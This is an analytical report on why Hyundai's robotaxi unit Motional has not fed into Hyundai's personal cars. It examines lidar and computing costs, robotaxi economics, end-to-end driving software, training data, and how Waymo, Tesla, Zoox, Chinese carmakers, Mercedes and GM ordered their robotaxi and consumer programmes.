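Overlapping sensors can also expose mistakes that don't trigger a fault warning. If the lidar detects something solid where the camera software detects an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down while it gathers more data. But some disagreements are false alarms, since a cloud of steam can produce a lidar echo too. A car that brakes for every disagreement would be unpleasant to ride in and might get hit from behind.

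Brakes and steering need backup for the same reason. In most cars, a driver can still press the pedal and turn the wheel if the power assistance fails, though it takes more effort. A robotaxi has nobody to do that, so Motional's duplicate systems have to take over. They can be simpler than the main ones because they only have to work until the car stops.

Nvidia's *In-Vehicle Computing* describes the redundancy that Level 4 requires as coming from two Thor chips on one board and the full sensor set, which includes a lidar. By that specification, a Hyundai sold without a lidar in 2028 would lack part of the Level 4 hardware, and a software update couldn't add it.

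### What lidar costs now

The best public evidence on prices comes from Hesai, a Chinese company that leads its home market in long-range lidar for driver assistance. Hesai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports shipments of 1,099,998 lidars and product revenue of RMB1,539 million. That works out to an average of about RMB1,400 ($206) per lidar, or roughly 300,000 won at January's exchange rate of about 1,460 won to the dollar. The true average is probably slightly lower, since product revenue includes some robot parts.

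The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about RMB2,200, so the average fell by more than a third in a year. Hesai reports lower selling prices, but part of the fall could also come from a change in what it sells, because shipments of lidars for robots grew faster than those for cars.

Cheap robot lidars could also lower the combined average, but Hesai's driver-assistance lidars alone averaged at most $270, or just under 400,000 won. That would be their average price if Hesai had given away all 260,653 of its robot lidars and earned all its product revenue from the 839,345 it sold for driver assistance. "Millions of won" means at least 2 million, more than five times as much.

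The insider could still be right about robotaxis. Hesai doesn't publish a separate price for the lidars it sells to robotaxi companies, and a longer-range sensor made in small numbers could cost several times the average. Hyundai might also pay more than Hesai's Chinese customers, particularly if it has to buy from another supplier for some markets. But the insider was explaining why mass-market cars can't carry several lidars, and Chinese carmakers already sell some that do.

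Li Auto, for instance, has extended multi-lidar designs from its larger models to the L6, which Hesai puts in the RMB250,000 class, or about $37,000. The L6 can have up to four Hesai lidars, which would cost Li Auto about $800 to $1,100 at the average prices above, or 2% to 3% of the car's price. The version with all four may cost more than RMB250,000, and the price of a whole car doesn't show what Li Auto charges for the sensors.

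Lidar is also spreading beyond a few models. Hesai (2025) announced that its two largest driver-assistance customers would use its lidars on all their 2026 models. Toyota's joint venture with the Chinese carmaker GAC has chosen Hesai's lidars for a second electric car, the bZ7.

Computers are harder to price, because Nvidia lists the performance of Hyperion 10 but not what carmakers pay for it. Each of Hyperion 10's two Thor chips can perform up to 1,000 trillion simple calculations a second. Together they have about four times the capacity of the pair in Hyperion 8, which Nvidia rates only up to Level 3.

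Motional's choice of software also affects this cost. Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026) reports that Motional's executives think some rivals' systems work but cost too much because they combine many specialised AI models. Motional wants fewer, larger models. However, The Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous Driving That Prioritizes Customer Convenience and Safety Regulations* notes that end-to-end driving needs powerful, expensive processors. Motional could save on engineering in each new city but need a more expensive computer in each car. Major told reporters in January that Motional was looking for ways to cut that cost, including partnerships.

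### Ten thousand dollars on a taxi and on a family car

Suppose the extra hardware for driverless operation costs $10,000 per car. This is a round number, not an estimate of what Motional pays. If the robotaxi drives 250,000 miles before Motional retires it, the hardware costs 4 cents a mile.

If a human driver earns $20 an hour after paying for the car and averages 15 miles an hour, including waiting time, the driver's labour costs $1.33 a mile. Since the fare is the same with or without a driver, the operator can spend the saved wages on sensors and everything else that replaces the driver.

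Sensors may well be a smaller part of that bill than operations. Staff have to clean and charge the cars, park them in a depot and check that their sensors are still aligned, and remote assistance agents have to be on duty. The table adds rough assumptions about these costs for a car that runs ten hours a day.

| Cost | Assumption | Per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hardware | $10,000 over 250,000 miles | $0.04 |
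| Remote assistance | One agent at $30 an hour for ten cars | $0.20 |
| Cleaning, charging and depot | $30 per car per day | $0.20 |
| **Total** | | **$0.44** |
| Human driver, for comparison | $20 an hour | $1.33 |

On these figures a robotaxi saves 89 cents a mile, so the extra hardware could cost up to $230,000 before it cancelled the saving. Even if the car lasted only 100,000 miles, $10,000 of hardware would cost 10 cents a mile.

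The result depends much more on staff. If each agent could look after only two cars, remote assistance would cost $1 a mile and use up most of the saving. In its plan for emergency services in Nevada, Motional (2026) names employees in the robotaxi's front seat or in a support car directly behind it as the first contact after an incident. It uses the support cars only for driverless operation. If one followed every paid trip, its driver would cost as much as the driver the robotaxi replaces, and the service would lose money on labour alone. A young company might accept that loss for a few months, but not across a large fleet.

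Hyundai also has development costs to recover. It had invested about $3.4 billion in Motional by January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily. At 89 cents a mile, before Uber's share of the fare, Motional would need 3.8 billion miles to earn that back, which would take two dozen cars almost 2,900 years if each drove 150 miles a day. The distance is about 14 times what Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June.

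Major said in January that no company yet had a cost-efficient self-driving system, and according to AiSeek, she still considered profitable Level 4 an unsolved problem in December. Cheaper lidar will help, but in the example above, even free hardware would save only 4 cents a mile.

For a household, the same $10,000 is added to the price of the car. If the car lasts 150,000 miles, the hardware would cost just under 7 cents per mile, similar to the cost for a robotaxi. But the owner has no driver's wages to save, and Level 2++ doesn't save the owner any time either, because someone still has to watch the road.

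A household might pay much more for a car that needed no supervision. Major told George (2026), in *Hyundai Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Service*, that she hopes such a system will eventually be "on everybody's own car", so that parents could play with their children in the back seat. The cost argument against robotaxi hardware is therefore strongest for supervised cars, whose buyers would pay for the spares and still have to supervise.

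The carmaker's total cost also depends on how many cars get the equipment. Adding $10,000 of equipment to each car costs $240,000 for two dozen robotaxis and $1 billion for 100,000 personal cars, which Hyundai would have to recover from the buyers. Those buyers would also have to keep the sensors clean and pay to realign them after a bumper is damaged, work that Motional does for its own fleet.

### What the price can't explain

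The cost of the robotaxi's full equipment is a good reason not to sell it to families, and Hyundai doesn't need it in its personal cars. The cars it plans for 2028 will use cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar. Major noted in 2023 that radar had been part of driver assistance in consumer cars for years. Hyundai could have bought the sensors for a supervised car well before 2028 if it had had suitable software.

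George reported in January that Hyundai sold no hands-free driving system, while General Motors sold Super Cruise and Ford sold BlueCruise. Both systems are for highways, which makes them easier to develop than the one Tesla sells. Sensor prices can't explain why Hyundai had no such system, since General Motors and Ford buy their parts in the same market.

Lidar would not have made a Hyundai with a supervised driving system unaffordable either. At $270 each, lidars for 100,000 cars would cost $27 million, less than 1% of what Hyundai has put into Motional. Fitting one to each of the 7 million cars that Hyundai and Kia sell in a year would cost about $1.9 billion, which is a good reason to leave lidar off the basic models but not to delay the whole system.

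Leaving out lidar makes Motional's work harder to reuse, because the robotaxi's software requires data that a cheaper Ioniq 5 without lidar couldn't supply.

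## Driving software and training data

The work needed to adapt Motional's software to a family car without lidar depends on how that software turns sensor data into driving. The experts in The Korea Daily say robotaxis follow rules that engineers write in advance, based on high-precision maps, while Level 2++ systems use an end-to-end model that learns to drive from data. Their description of robotaxis used to fit Motional fairly well, but the company has been moving away from written rules since at least early 2025.

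### Modules and written rules

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. In a modular system, a perception program finds the pedestrian in the sensor data and draws a box around them. A tracking program matches the box to earlier ones and works out the pedestrian's speed. A prediction program estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The planner looks up the lanes on a stored map, applies its rules about giving way, and chooses the car's path and speed.

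Engineers can check each stage against a known answer. For example, they can count how many pedestrians the perception program found in a recording where people have marked every one. If the car brakes late, engineers can tell from the logs whether it detected the pedestrian late or detected them in time but planned badly.

Hu (2025), who leads a team of engineers at Motional, describes the weaknesses of this design in *Technical Speaking*. Each module passes on only the information that engineers chose to include. If a pedestrian is staring at a phone, the planner may receive only a box with a speed and no information about the phone. Small errors also grow as they pass through the modules. If the tracker is wrong about the pedestrian's speed by half a metre per second, the predicted position is off by 1.5 metres after three seconds, which can place the pedestrian in the lane instead of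 on the kerb.

The rules also cause problems as they multiply. A rule against crossing a solid line conflicts with a rule for passing a stopped delivery van, so developers add an exception, which then interacts with a third rule. Hu writes that such planners become brittle and hard to extend to new operating domains. Major made a similar complaint about the company's 2024 system.

### One network from sensors to path

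An end-to-end model takes in camera images, the car's speed and sometimes other sensor data, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Conventional control software then turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers usually begin with imitation learning. They show the model recordings of human driving, compare its path with the one the driver took, and adjust the model's internal numbers ("weights") to reduce the difference. Engineers don't write rules for things like parked vans, and the model can learn to use details such as a phone in a pedestrian's hand if they help predict what a good driver does.

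However, the model is harder to check. GM's *Compound AI* lists the drawbacks: the model needs a great deal of data, engineers struggle to see how it reached a decision, and it has no clear internal boundaries at which to test it. Engineers therefore have to judge the driving as a whole.

Adapting a published driving model to a new car is harder than it sounds. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for Toyota's North American research arm. The researchers trained the model on human driving, where a car that is already slowing down has a driver who has decided to brake. The model therefore learned to predict braking from the car's acceleration instead of from the road, but that clue disappears when no human is driving. The researchers fixed this partly by blanking out the acceleration in half of the training examples.

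They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and earns a reward for good ones. When they rewarded the quality of each whole planned path, the model's score on recorded footage rose from 0.784 to 0.809. But in a simulator where the car followed its own plans, the success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1%, and the collision rate rose from 7.8% to 12.2%. Each plan started about 0.7 metres per second too fast. This barely affected the score, but the car carries out only the first half-second of a plan before making a new one, so it kept repeating the worst part. When the researchers rewarded what the car would do and kept the start of each plan close to human driving, the success rate rose to 95.2%.

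The simulator test consisted of 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original model had failed on them, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary driving. The results do show that a model can improve on a benchmark while driving worse, which makes it harder for a company to judge from test scores whether its software is ready.

### Motional's position in the middle

Planning was the part of Motional's system that still ran on written rules, and Tech Brew (2025) reported in March 2025 that the company's main focus was adding machine learning to it. Hu had described the first version of the new planner a month earlier. PredictNet, a network Motional had built to forecast what other road users will do, encodes the scene and proposes a small set of paths. A conventional optimisation program adds more paths, and a ranking model then selects one by scoring them all for safety,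 comfort and resemblance to human driving.

Motional trains this planner over many simulated steps, so that it has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The same approach fixed the Toyota team's model. A naive version of this training takes more than ten times as much computing, though Hu says his team has since cut the computing needed by a factor of more than eight.

This first planner seems to have worked from vehicles, pedestrians and map features that other software had identified. It replaced only the last steps in the chain, and Hu calls it a step towards a fully end-to-end system. In January 2026 Hyundai still described Motional as in transition.

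Motional aims to replace many specialised networks with a few big ones, called "Large Driving Models". Major (2025) explains in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* that every small model needs its own data, training and corrections each time the company enters a new city. She told Tech Brew that with the larger models, Motional should only need to collect some data and retrain for a city with different traffic lights.

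Major doesn't want to use a purely end-to-end system. She thinks one can become an 80% to 90% solution, perhaps 95%, but that this isn't good enough to remove the driver. She doesn't say what the percentages measure, so they are only her opinion. Her reasoning makes sense, though, because an attentive owner can compensate for software that isn't reliable enough for a robotaxi. If she is right, an end-to-end design suits Atria AI in the cars due in 2029 but will be harder to justify when Hyundai extends Atria AI to Level 4.

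Motional therefore keeps what Major calls "safety backstops" around the learned models. She doesn't list them, but they presumably include the fault monitors and the separate emergency-braking system. Motional's self-assessment also mentions principles that define safe driving within the operating domain. Before any software update reaches public roads, Motional checks that the software can still do what it did before, runs the code on the car's actual hardware, and replays hundreds of thousands of recorded miles.

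GM, which promotes its own design, argues that guardrails make an end-to-end model safer but leave it nearly as hard to inspect and validate. Motional's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* introduces a method, developed with MIT and published in *Nature*, for making such models' decisions easier to interpret.

For personal cars, 42dot is also developing a "vision-language-action" model alongside its end-to-end model. It adds a step of reasoning in words between seeing and acting. 최 reports that the company expects this step to improve the model's judgement in complicated traffic and make its decisions easier to explain. 42dot is still testing the model in simulation and, according to Lee, plans to put it in real cars between late 2026 and early 2027.

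Both halves of the group are building large learned models that they hope they can inspect. The robotaxi's software can also rely on a detailed map, lidar and a layer of safeguards for a car with nobody at the wheel, whereas The Korea Daily describes Level 2++ systems as working from camera images and an ordinary navigation map.

### Can the two models be shared?

Jeon Byung-wook, who heads the centre for AI and autonomous driving at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, gives the strongest technical reason for keeping the programmes apart. A Level 4 car carries many sensors, from cameras to lidar, and engineers build its AI model to match them. He told The Korea Daily that the Level 4 and Level 2++ models are "fundamentally not shareable".

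If "share" means copying the finished model from one car to the other, recent experiments support him. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), from Porsche and two German universities, used a simulator to film the same traffic with 14 camera layouts that differed only in the cameras' position, direction and field of view. They trained four object-detection models on one layout at a time and tested them on the others. When the field of view changed, three of the four models failed almost completely.

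Training on a mixture of layouts helped only partly. A model trained on six layouts scored 38% to 71% lower on three unfamiliar ones than models trained on those layouts. These small models performed poorly even on their own layouts, and a larger one might perform better. But this drop occurred with only cameras involved, and a personal Ioniq 5 would also lack the lidar.

The Toyota experiment points the other way. Zhu and colleagues took a published detector that had learned from one research car and installed it on a car with five cameras. At first it was nearly useless, scoring 0.041 for vehicles on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then made three corrections without touching the network's weights:

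- They redrew the new car's images to look as if the original cameras had taken them.
- They compensated for the different height of the cameras.
- They made the model update its memory twice a second, as in training, although the new cameras recorded ten frames a second.

The score rose to 0.420, and about half of the gain came from correcting the timing. The model's apparent failure to detect objects was largely due to an error in how much time had passed. The network's design also mattered. On a car with a single camera, the same detector scored 0.014 before any correction, while another detector that explicitly uses the camera's known position scored 0.392.

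Engineers can solve much of the problem of moving between sets of cameras with geometric and timing corrections, so "fundamentally" is too strong a word for it. However, an adapted detector isn't a finished product, and the path-planning model needed more training before it drove well in the new car.

If a model has learned to read distances from a lidar, redrawing camera images can't replace the measurements it loses when the lidar is removed, so Hyundai would at least have to retrain the parts of the model that use them. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) describes making a single model work reliably with varied sensors as "a practical yet largely unsolved question". The car can also matter, since a heavy van brakes and turns differently from an Ioniq 5. According to *MVAdapt* (2026), most research on end-to-end driving assumes that the vehicle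 never changes.

Data transfers between personal cars and robotaxis more easily than models do. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how Waymo converts ordinary dashcam video into the eight camera views and lidar readings that a robotaxi would have recorded. Training the converter required matching pairs of both kinds of recording, which nobody had. The researchers created these pairs by reconstructing about 100,000 ten-second scenes in 3D from robotaxi data and filming each one with a virtual dashcam.

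That preparatory step is close to what Hyundai would need. Motional's recordings contain more than a cheaper car's sensors would capture, so Hyundai could use the same technique to generate the views a personal car's cameras would record, then train Atria on them. The virtual views are best near the positions of the real cameras, but this is only a modest restriction when both cars are Ioniq 5s. However, Wang and colleagues warn that even a model trained on data from many kinds of vehicle needs rigorous testing on each one.

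Hyundai expects its robotaxis and personal cars to share a good deal. It is standardising sensors across the group around Hyperion 10, and says it will fully connect the data and validation systems of Motional, 42dot and the AVP Division. It also plans to extend Atria to Level 4. One family of models would then serve both kinds of car, as Tesla's already does.

Standard sensors would remove many of the differences that made the models in the Porsche study fail. The biggest difference will remain at first, because the personal cars due in 2028 have no lidar. Hyundai plans to start with Atria, its model for personal cars, and add what Level 4 needs. Jeon rejects the reverse approach, which is to strip down Motional's model for use in personal cars. Hyundai's plan avoids taking sensors away from a model that depends on them, but the extended Atria would have to meet the much higher standard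 required of a driverless car, and Hyundai would then own two Level 4 systems.

Jeon is therefore right that Hyundai couldn't have used Motional's model unchanged in a family car. But he hasn't shown that the group couldn't have adapted it, or used Motional's data and tools to develop Atria sooner. The announcement about connecting those systems came in January 2026, more than five years after Hyundai co-founded Motional.

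### How Hyundai collects and uses data

Learned models improve through a cycle that Hyundai calls a "data flywheel". About 40 special cars each record more than 80 hours of driving a week, by day and night, to capture roadworks, bad weather, sudden lane changes and cars parked in narrow side streets. Software then picks out the situations that the current model got wrong or had difficulty with, and engineers train the next version on those first.

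Hyundai tests the new version in simulation before putting it in a car. Its engineers rebuild recorded scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs that a computer can quickly draw from any viewpoint. They can then replay a near miss a thousand times, making the other car a little faster or placing the pedestrian a step further out. The improved model goes into the test cars, which record new difficulties, and the cycle repeats.

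Motional runs a similar cycle in the United States. Hyundai Motor Group's *The Road to Commercializing Level 4 Autonomy* describes a system Motional is building to take in petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of fleet data every day, search it for rare cases, and retrain the models.

Hyundai hasn't disclosed how much driving data it has, but the amount can be estimated from the figures for its 40 cars. At 80 hours a week each, they record 166,400 hours a year, or about 4 million miles at an assumed average of 25 mph. The table compares this with Lee's estimates for three competitors.

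| Source of data | Miles |
|---|---|
| Hyundai's 40 collection cars | About 4 million a year |
| Baidu, up to mid-2025 | About 68 million |
| Waymo, up to mid-2025 | About 99 million |
| Tesla, up to the end of 2025 | About 7 billion |
| 700,000 customer cars at 10,000 miles each | 7 billion a year |

The 40 cars would need almost 1,700 years to match Tesla's driving total. If customers drove 700,000 cars, a tenth of what Hyundai and Kia sell annually, they could match it in one year. Lee doesn't say who estimated Tesla's total or how much of that driving Tesla kept as usable recordings, so the comparison is only good for the order of magnitude, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

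### Why miles are not equal

Most miles add little to a model's training. After the first ten quiet commutes down a highway, a thousand more add little, and a company wouldn't want to upload or store them all. The useful miles contain something the model gets wrong. If a particular odd event happens once in a million miles, Hyundai's collection cars will encounter it about four times a year, while 700,000 customer cars would encounter it 7,000 times. The collection cars can partly make up for this by going where trouble is likely, such as roadworks, but their drivers can't seek out unpredictable events like a mattress falling off a truck.

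Where the training data comes from also matters. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested an end-to-end model, trained only on driving in Boston, in three districts of Singapore. The average error in its planned path rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres, and its collision rate in the test rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. This was a severe test because Singapore drives on the left, and letting the model adapt as it drove recovered some of the loss. Even so, driving data from Las Vegas is probably less useful in Seoul than in Las Vegas.

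A small service area favours the robotaxi because the same amount of driving covers each street more often. If Motional's service area contained 100 miles of street, a million miles of driving would cover each stretch 10,000 times. The United States has roughly 4 million miles of public road, and the same driving would cover a quarter of it once. Motional can therefore learn its streets thoroughly with an amount of data that would be far too small for a car sold nationwide. This is the best support for the experts' view that a restricted area makes development easier.

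How much data a task needs also depends on the model's earlier training. Zhu and colleagues built their whole planning benchmark, including its training data, from 13.2 kilometres of downtown driving. A few miles can be enough to adapt a trained model to a new car and a familiar district. Learning to handle the rare events that separate a good driver-assistance system from a safe driverless one may take billions of miles.

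### The five-year claim

Hyundai expects its car sales to close the data gap. At the September media day, the group said that once mass production is under way, it could take less than five years to overtake its competitors' accumulated data. Lee attributes the claim to Jeong Seong-gyun, a group lead in 42dot's Atria division, while 최 attributes it to Kwon Jeong-hyeon, who heads autonomous driving development for the whole group. Both men took questions that day, so each may have said it.

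The claim is plausible if we consider only the quantity of data. Suppose Hyundai sells the same number of data-collecting cars every year and each drives 10,000 miles a year. After five years, the cars will have been on the road for an average of two and a half years. To match Tesla's 7 billion miles by then, Hyundai would have to sell 56,000 of them a year, less than 1% of its sales. But Tesla's total will keep growing. If it grows tenfold by then, Hyundai would have to sell 560,000 a year, or 8% of its sales, and every owner would have to let the car send data back.

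Kwon called this scale only potential, and said it matters more to pick out the cases that the AI handles poorly. He described the flywheel's speed as the product of scale, quality, efficiency and operations, so the other factors can't make up for one that is close to zero. Scale is currently the weak factor. Hyundai needs data from many cars to build a good Level 2++ system, but to get that data it needs many cars that already have such a system, or at least the cameras and computers for one.

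Nvidia's software would let Hyundai collect training data from customers' cars before its own software is ready, which may matter as much to Hyundai as the year it saves. If the group sells 100,000 Nvidia-based cars during 2028 and each covers 5,000 miles by December, they will drive 500 million miles, about 120 times what the collection cars record in a year. Tesla has been gathering data from its customers' driving for years, whereas Hyundai will start only about a year before Atria is due.

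## How other companies order robotaxis and personal cars

Waymo has thousands of driverless taxis, but no car that people can buy uses its system. Tesla sold supervised city driving for years before it ran a robotaxi. Either order is therefore technically possible, and a company's choice seems to depend largely on the business it started with. Waymo had no car customers, while Tesla had a large fleet that it could update.

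General Motors is Hyundai's closest precedent because it also had both a car business and a robotaxi company. In 2022 GM's subsidiary Cruise was carrying paying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars, while buyers of GM's own cars could drive hands-free only on highways.

The table compares the main US robotaxi services in late 2026.

| Company | Robotaxis | Where the public can ride without a driver | Same system in personal cars? |
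|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 | 15 US cities | No |
| Tesla | More than 1,300 | Eight cities in Texas and Florida | Yes, with the owner supervising |
| Zoox | Up to 2,500 new ones allowed a year | Las Vegas and parts of San Francisco | No |
| Motional | Fewer than two dozen | Las Vegas | No |

### Waymo and Zoox

Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites an October report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. It had about 4,000 at the time, so it would have to double its fleet in ten weeks to meet the 2026 target. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in September to pay for its expansion.

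Most of Waymo's cars are in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's September breakdown, with more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver. Waymo still expands its operating domain piece by piece. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company announced the expansion, across five areas, in late October.

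Waymo also shrinks its cars' operating domain when it has to. This year it kept them off freeways for more than two months. A carmaker that disabled automated highway driving in its customers' cars for that long would anger many of them.

Waymo's plans for personal cars are vague. In a joint announcement on 30 October, Toyota (2026) and Waymo said they would "continue to explore" the technology for privately owned Toyotas, but gave no product, automation level or date. They had reached a preliminary agreement 18 months earlier. The companies' plans for robotaxis are much more definite. Toyota will build electric bZ4X cars with Waymo's equipment at a plant in Toyota City, and they will start testing the fleet in Japan in 2027.

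One reason a driverless car is hard to sell to a household may be that it still needs remote help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a family that drove 10,000 miles a year would need help about once a week. If Toyota sold 100,000 driverless cars and each was driven that far, Waymo's staff would have to answer almost 5 million requests a year.

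A supervising owner could deal with most of those situations, but Waymo didn't trust people to supervise, which is the main reason it has no Level 2++ product. Google tried a supervised highway system on its own employees in the early 2010s, and John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had caught the employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company gave up on driver assistance and concentrated on cars that needed no driver. Its reason for staying out of personal cars was therefore different from Hyundai's problem.

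Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. An owner couldn't take over from the software, so the vehicle can't double as a Level 2 car. The design also needed a federal exemption, which NHTSA granted in July. In *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, Popa (2026) describes the exemption as the first to let a company charge for rides in such a vehicle. It lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

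Zoox started serving the Las Vegas airport in September, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). Motional's cars still can't serve the airport. Neither Waymo nor Zoox has yet turned its robotaxi software into a consumer product, so it isn't unusual that Motional hasn't either.

### Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2++ system, and customers began using early versions on city streets in 2020. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). More than three-quarters of the new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription. Tesla stopped selling the system outright in the United States early this year, when a subscription cost $99 a month.

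Tesla also offers Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in nine EU countries, and launched it in South Korea in November 2025. The Korean launch began with US-built cars, which can be sold there under American safety standards because of the US-South Korea trade agreement. Strict Korean rules may therefore restrict Hyundai's Korean-built cars more than imported Teslas.

The robotaxi service came later, starting in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys and a Tesla employee in each one. In spring 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had run only 25 cars without supervision, all in Texas. Most of its active robotaxis were in the San Francisco Bay Area and had a human supervising. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the fleet had grown to more than 1,300 by 2 December, based on the crowdsourced website Robotaxi Tracker.

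Tesla doesn't publish the share of its rides that are driverless. In Austin it is probably close to 100%. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that all 170 rides that Robotaxi Tracker followed over two weeks had no human supervisor. If those rides were a random sample, the rule of three would put the supervised share below 2%. But the data came from volunteers, who don't sample at random, and Robotaxi Tracker's creator had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team.

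Mileage is the only guide to how much of the whole fleet's driving is driverless. Tesla reported about 2 million driverless miles up to the end of September, then announced 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December without saying whether these included supervised ones. At least a fifth of the 10 million were therefore driverless. The share could be much higher, since 1,300 cars could add the other 8 million miles in those nine weeks by each driving about 100 miles a day.

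The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, has carried passengers in Austin since 3 September. It now also runs in Dallas and is due in Miami on 10 December. TechSpot wrote on 3 December that the car wasn't yet available to the general public, probably meaning that people couldn't buy one.

Tesla says buyers might receive their first Cybercabs by the end of the year, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they wouldn't be able to use them yet. Nobody can steer the car by hand, and Tesla doesn't expect to release driverless software to customers until around the second quarter of 2027.

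The Cybercab also has an unresolved legal problem. Zoox asked for an exemption, but Tesla certified that its car meets the federal standards. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the car, with answers due by 30 October. If Tesla needed an exemption like Zoox's, it could deploy up to 2,500 Cybercabs a year, while its production line can build more than 125,000.

#### From the robotaxi back to the owner's car

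Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that the robotaxis' software would reach customers' cars with version 15 of Full Self-Driving. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), the software will drive those cars without supervision only inside the robotaxi zones, at first as part of Tesla's fleet. So even a company with over a million supervised cars on the road has to keep Level 4 to a small operating domain. Tesla hasn't explained what owners will earn or who will insure the cars (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*).

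The Korea Daily says Tesla develops its robotaxi and its customers' cars with the same hardware and AI. This is the clearest counterexample to Jeon's view that Level 4 and Level 2++ models can't be shared. A company can share them if it gives both cars the same sensors from the start.

"The same hardware" doesn't include every Tesla, though. Tesla has acknowledged that cars with its older Hardware 3 computer can't drive unsupervised, although many of their owners paid for that ability in advance. When shareholders asked in October whether those owners would get a free upgrade, Tesla skipped the question, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

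Tesla's customer cars have given its robotaxis software, a production line and billions of miles of driving to learn from. They also bring in subscription fees, though less than you might expect. If all 1.74 million subscribers paid $99 a month, Tesla would receive about $520 million a quarter, less than a fifth of the $2.76 billion it spent on research and development in the third quarter. The true figure is lower because the 1.74 million includes people who bought the system outright. The research budget also covers humanoid robots and chips, so subscriptions may pay for a good part of the driving software, but the rest of Tesla's business has to cover the remainder.

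Distrust of either product can also hurt the other. The lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot concern supervised cars, but they could also put passengers off its robotaxis, which carry the same brand.

### XPeng, BYD and the Chinese robotaxi companies

The Chinese carmakers that Hyundai's chairman says are ahead of the company also began with personal cars. XPeng extended its city driving system to roads across China in 2024 without charging a separate fee. In February 2025 BYD made driver assistance standard on most of its range, including a small hatchback that cost less than $10,000. The cheapest version of the system handled only highways, and BYD kept city driving for cars with better sensors and computers.

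Lee notes that both companies collect driving data from these cars. A carmaker can start doing this before it has a good city system. BYD, for example, put cameras and a computer in cheap cars, sold them with highway assistance, and could then learn from wherever the owners drove. Hyundai could have done the same with a highway version of Atria.

XPeng has since added robotaxis to its plans. In November 2025 it announced three models and trial service in Guangzhou for 2026, using cameras without lidar. It also promised a version of its personal cars with the robotaxi's hardware. XPeng took a similar route to Tesla because it too already had software that drove customers around cities and wanted to remove the driver.

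Other Chinese companies have moved in the opposite direction, from robotaxis to personal cars. WeRide, which runs robotaxis, worked with the German parts supplier Bosch on a driver-assistance system for cars made by Chery. A robotaxi developer can therefore help build a consumer system, provided somebody designs it for the cheaper car and a carmaker wants to buy it. It isn't public how much of WeRide's robotaxi software ended up in the Chery system. Hyundai could have given Motional roughly the same job as WeRide, with 42dot or a parts supplier in Bosch's place.

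Selling supervised systems to millions of people also has risks. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a Chinese highway seconds after its driver took over from the assistance system, killing three students. The government then told all carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous" and tightened its control over software updates.

### Mercedes-Benz and General Motors

Mercedes-Benz bought its technology from another company, as Hyundai is now doing. It announced a partnership with Nvidia in June 2020 and planned to start selling the first cars in 2024. The first one, the electric CLA, arrived in 2025, and Mercedes scheduled the US version of its supervised city driving system for 2026. It priced the system at $3,950 for three years, or about $110 a month, slightly more than Tesla's subscription.

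Even with Nvidia's help, Mercedes took more than five years to get from the announcement to city driving in the United States, and missed the original date. Much of that time went into building software that Nvidia can now sell to other companies, so Hyundai should need less time. It will still have to make the software work with its own brakes, steering and electronics.

Like Kia with the EV9, Mercedes retreated from a higher level of automation. It sold a Level 3 system for slow highway traffic in Germany and parts of the United States, but left it out of the revised S-Class in January 2026. At about the same time, it announced plans with Nvidia for a driverless S-Class that passengers would order through Uber. Mercedes's personal cars came first, so nothing has passed to them from a robotaxi.

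GM is the more useful comparison. It has sold Super Cruise since 2017. In 2021 it announced Ultra Cruise, which was meant to handle 95% of driving situations, including those on city streets, starting in 2023. GM dropped Ultra Cruise before it reached customers and kept improving Super Cruise instead. Meanwhile, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, had put driverless cars on the streets of San Francisco.

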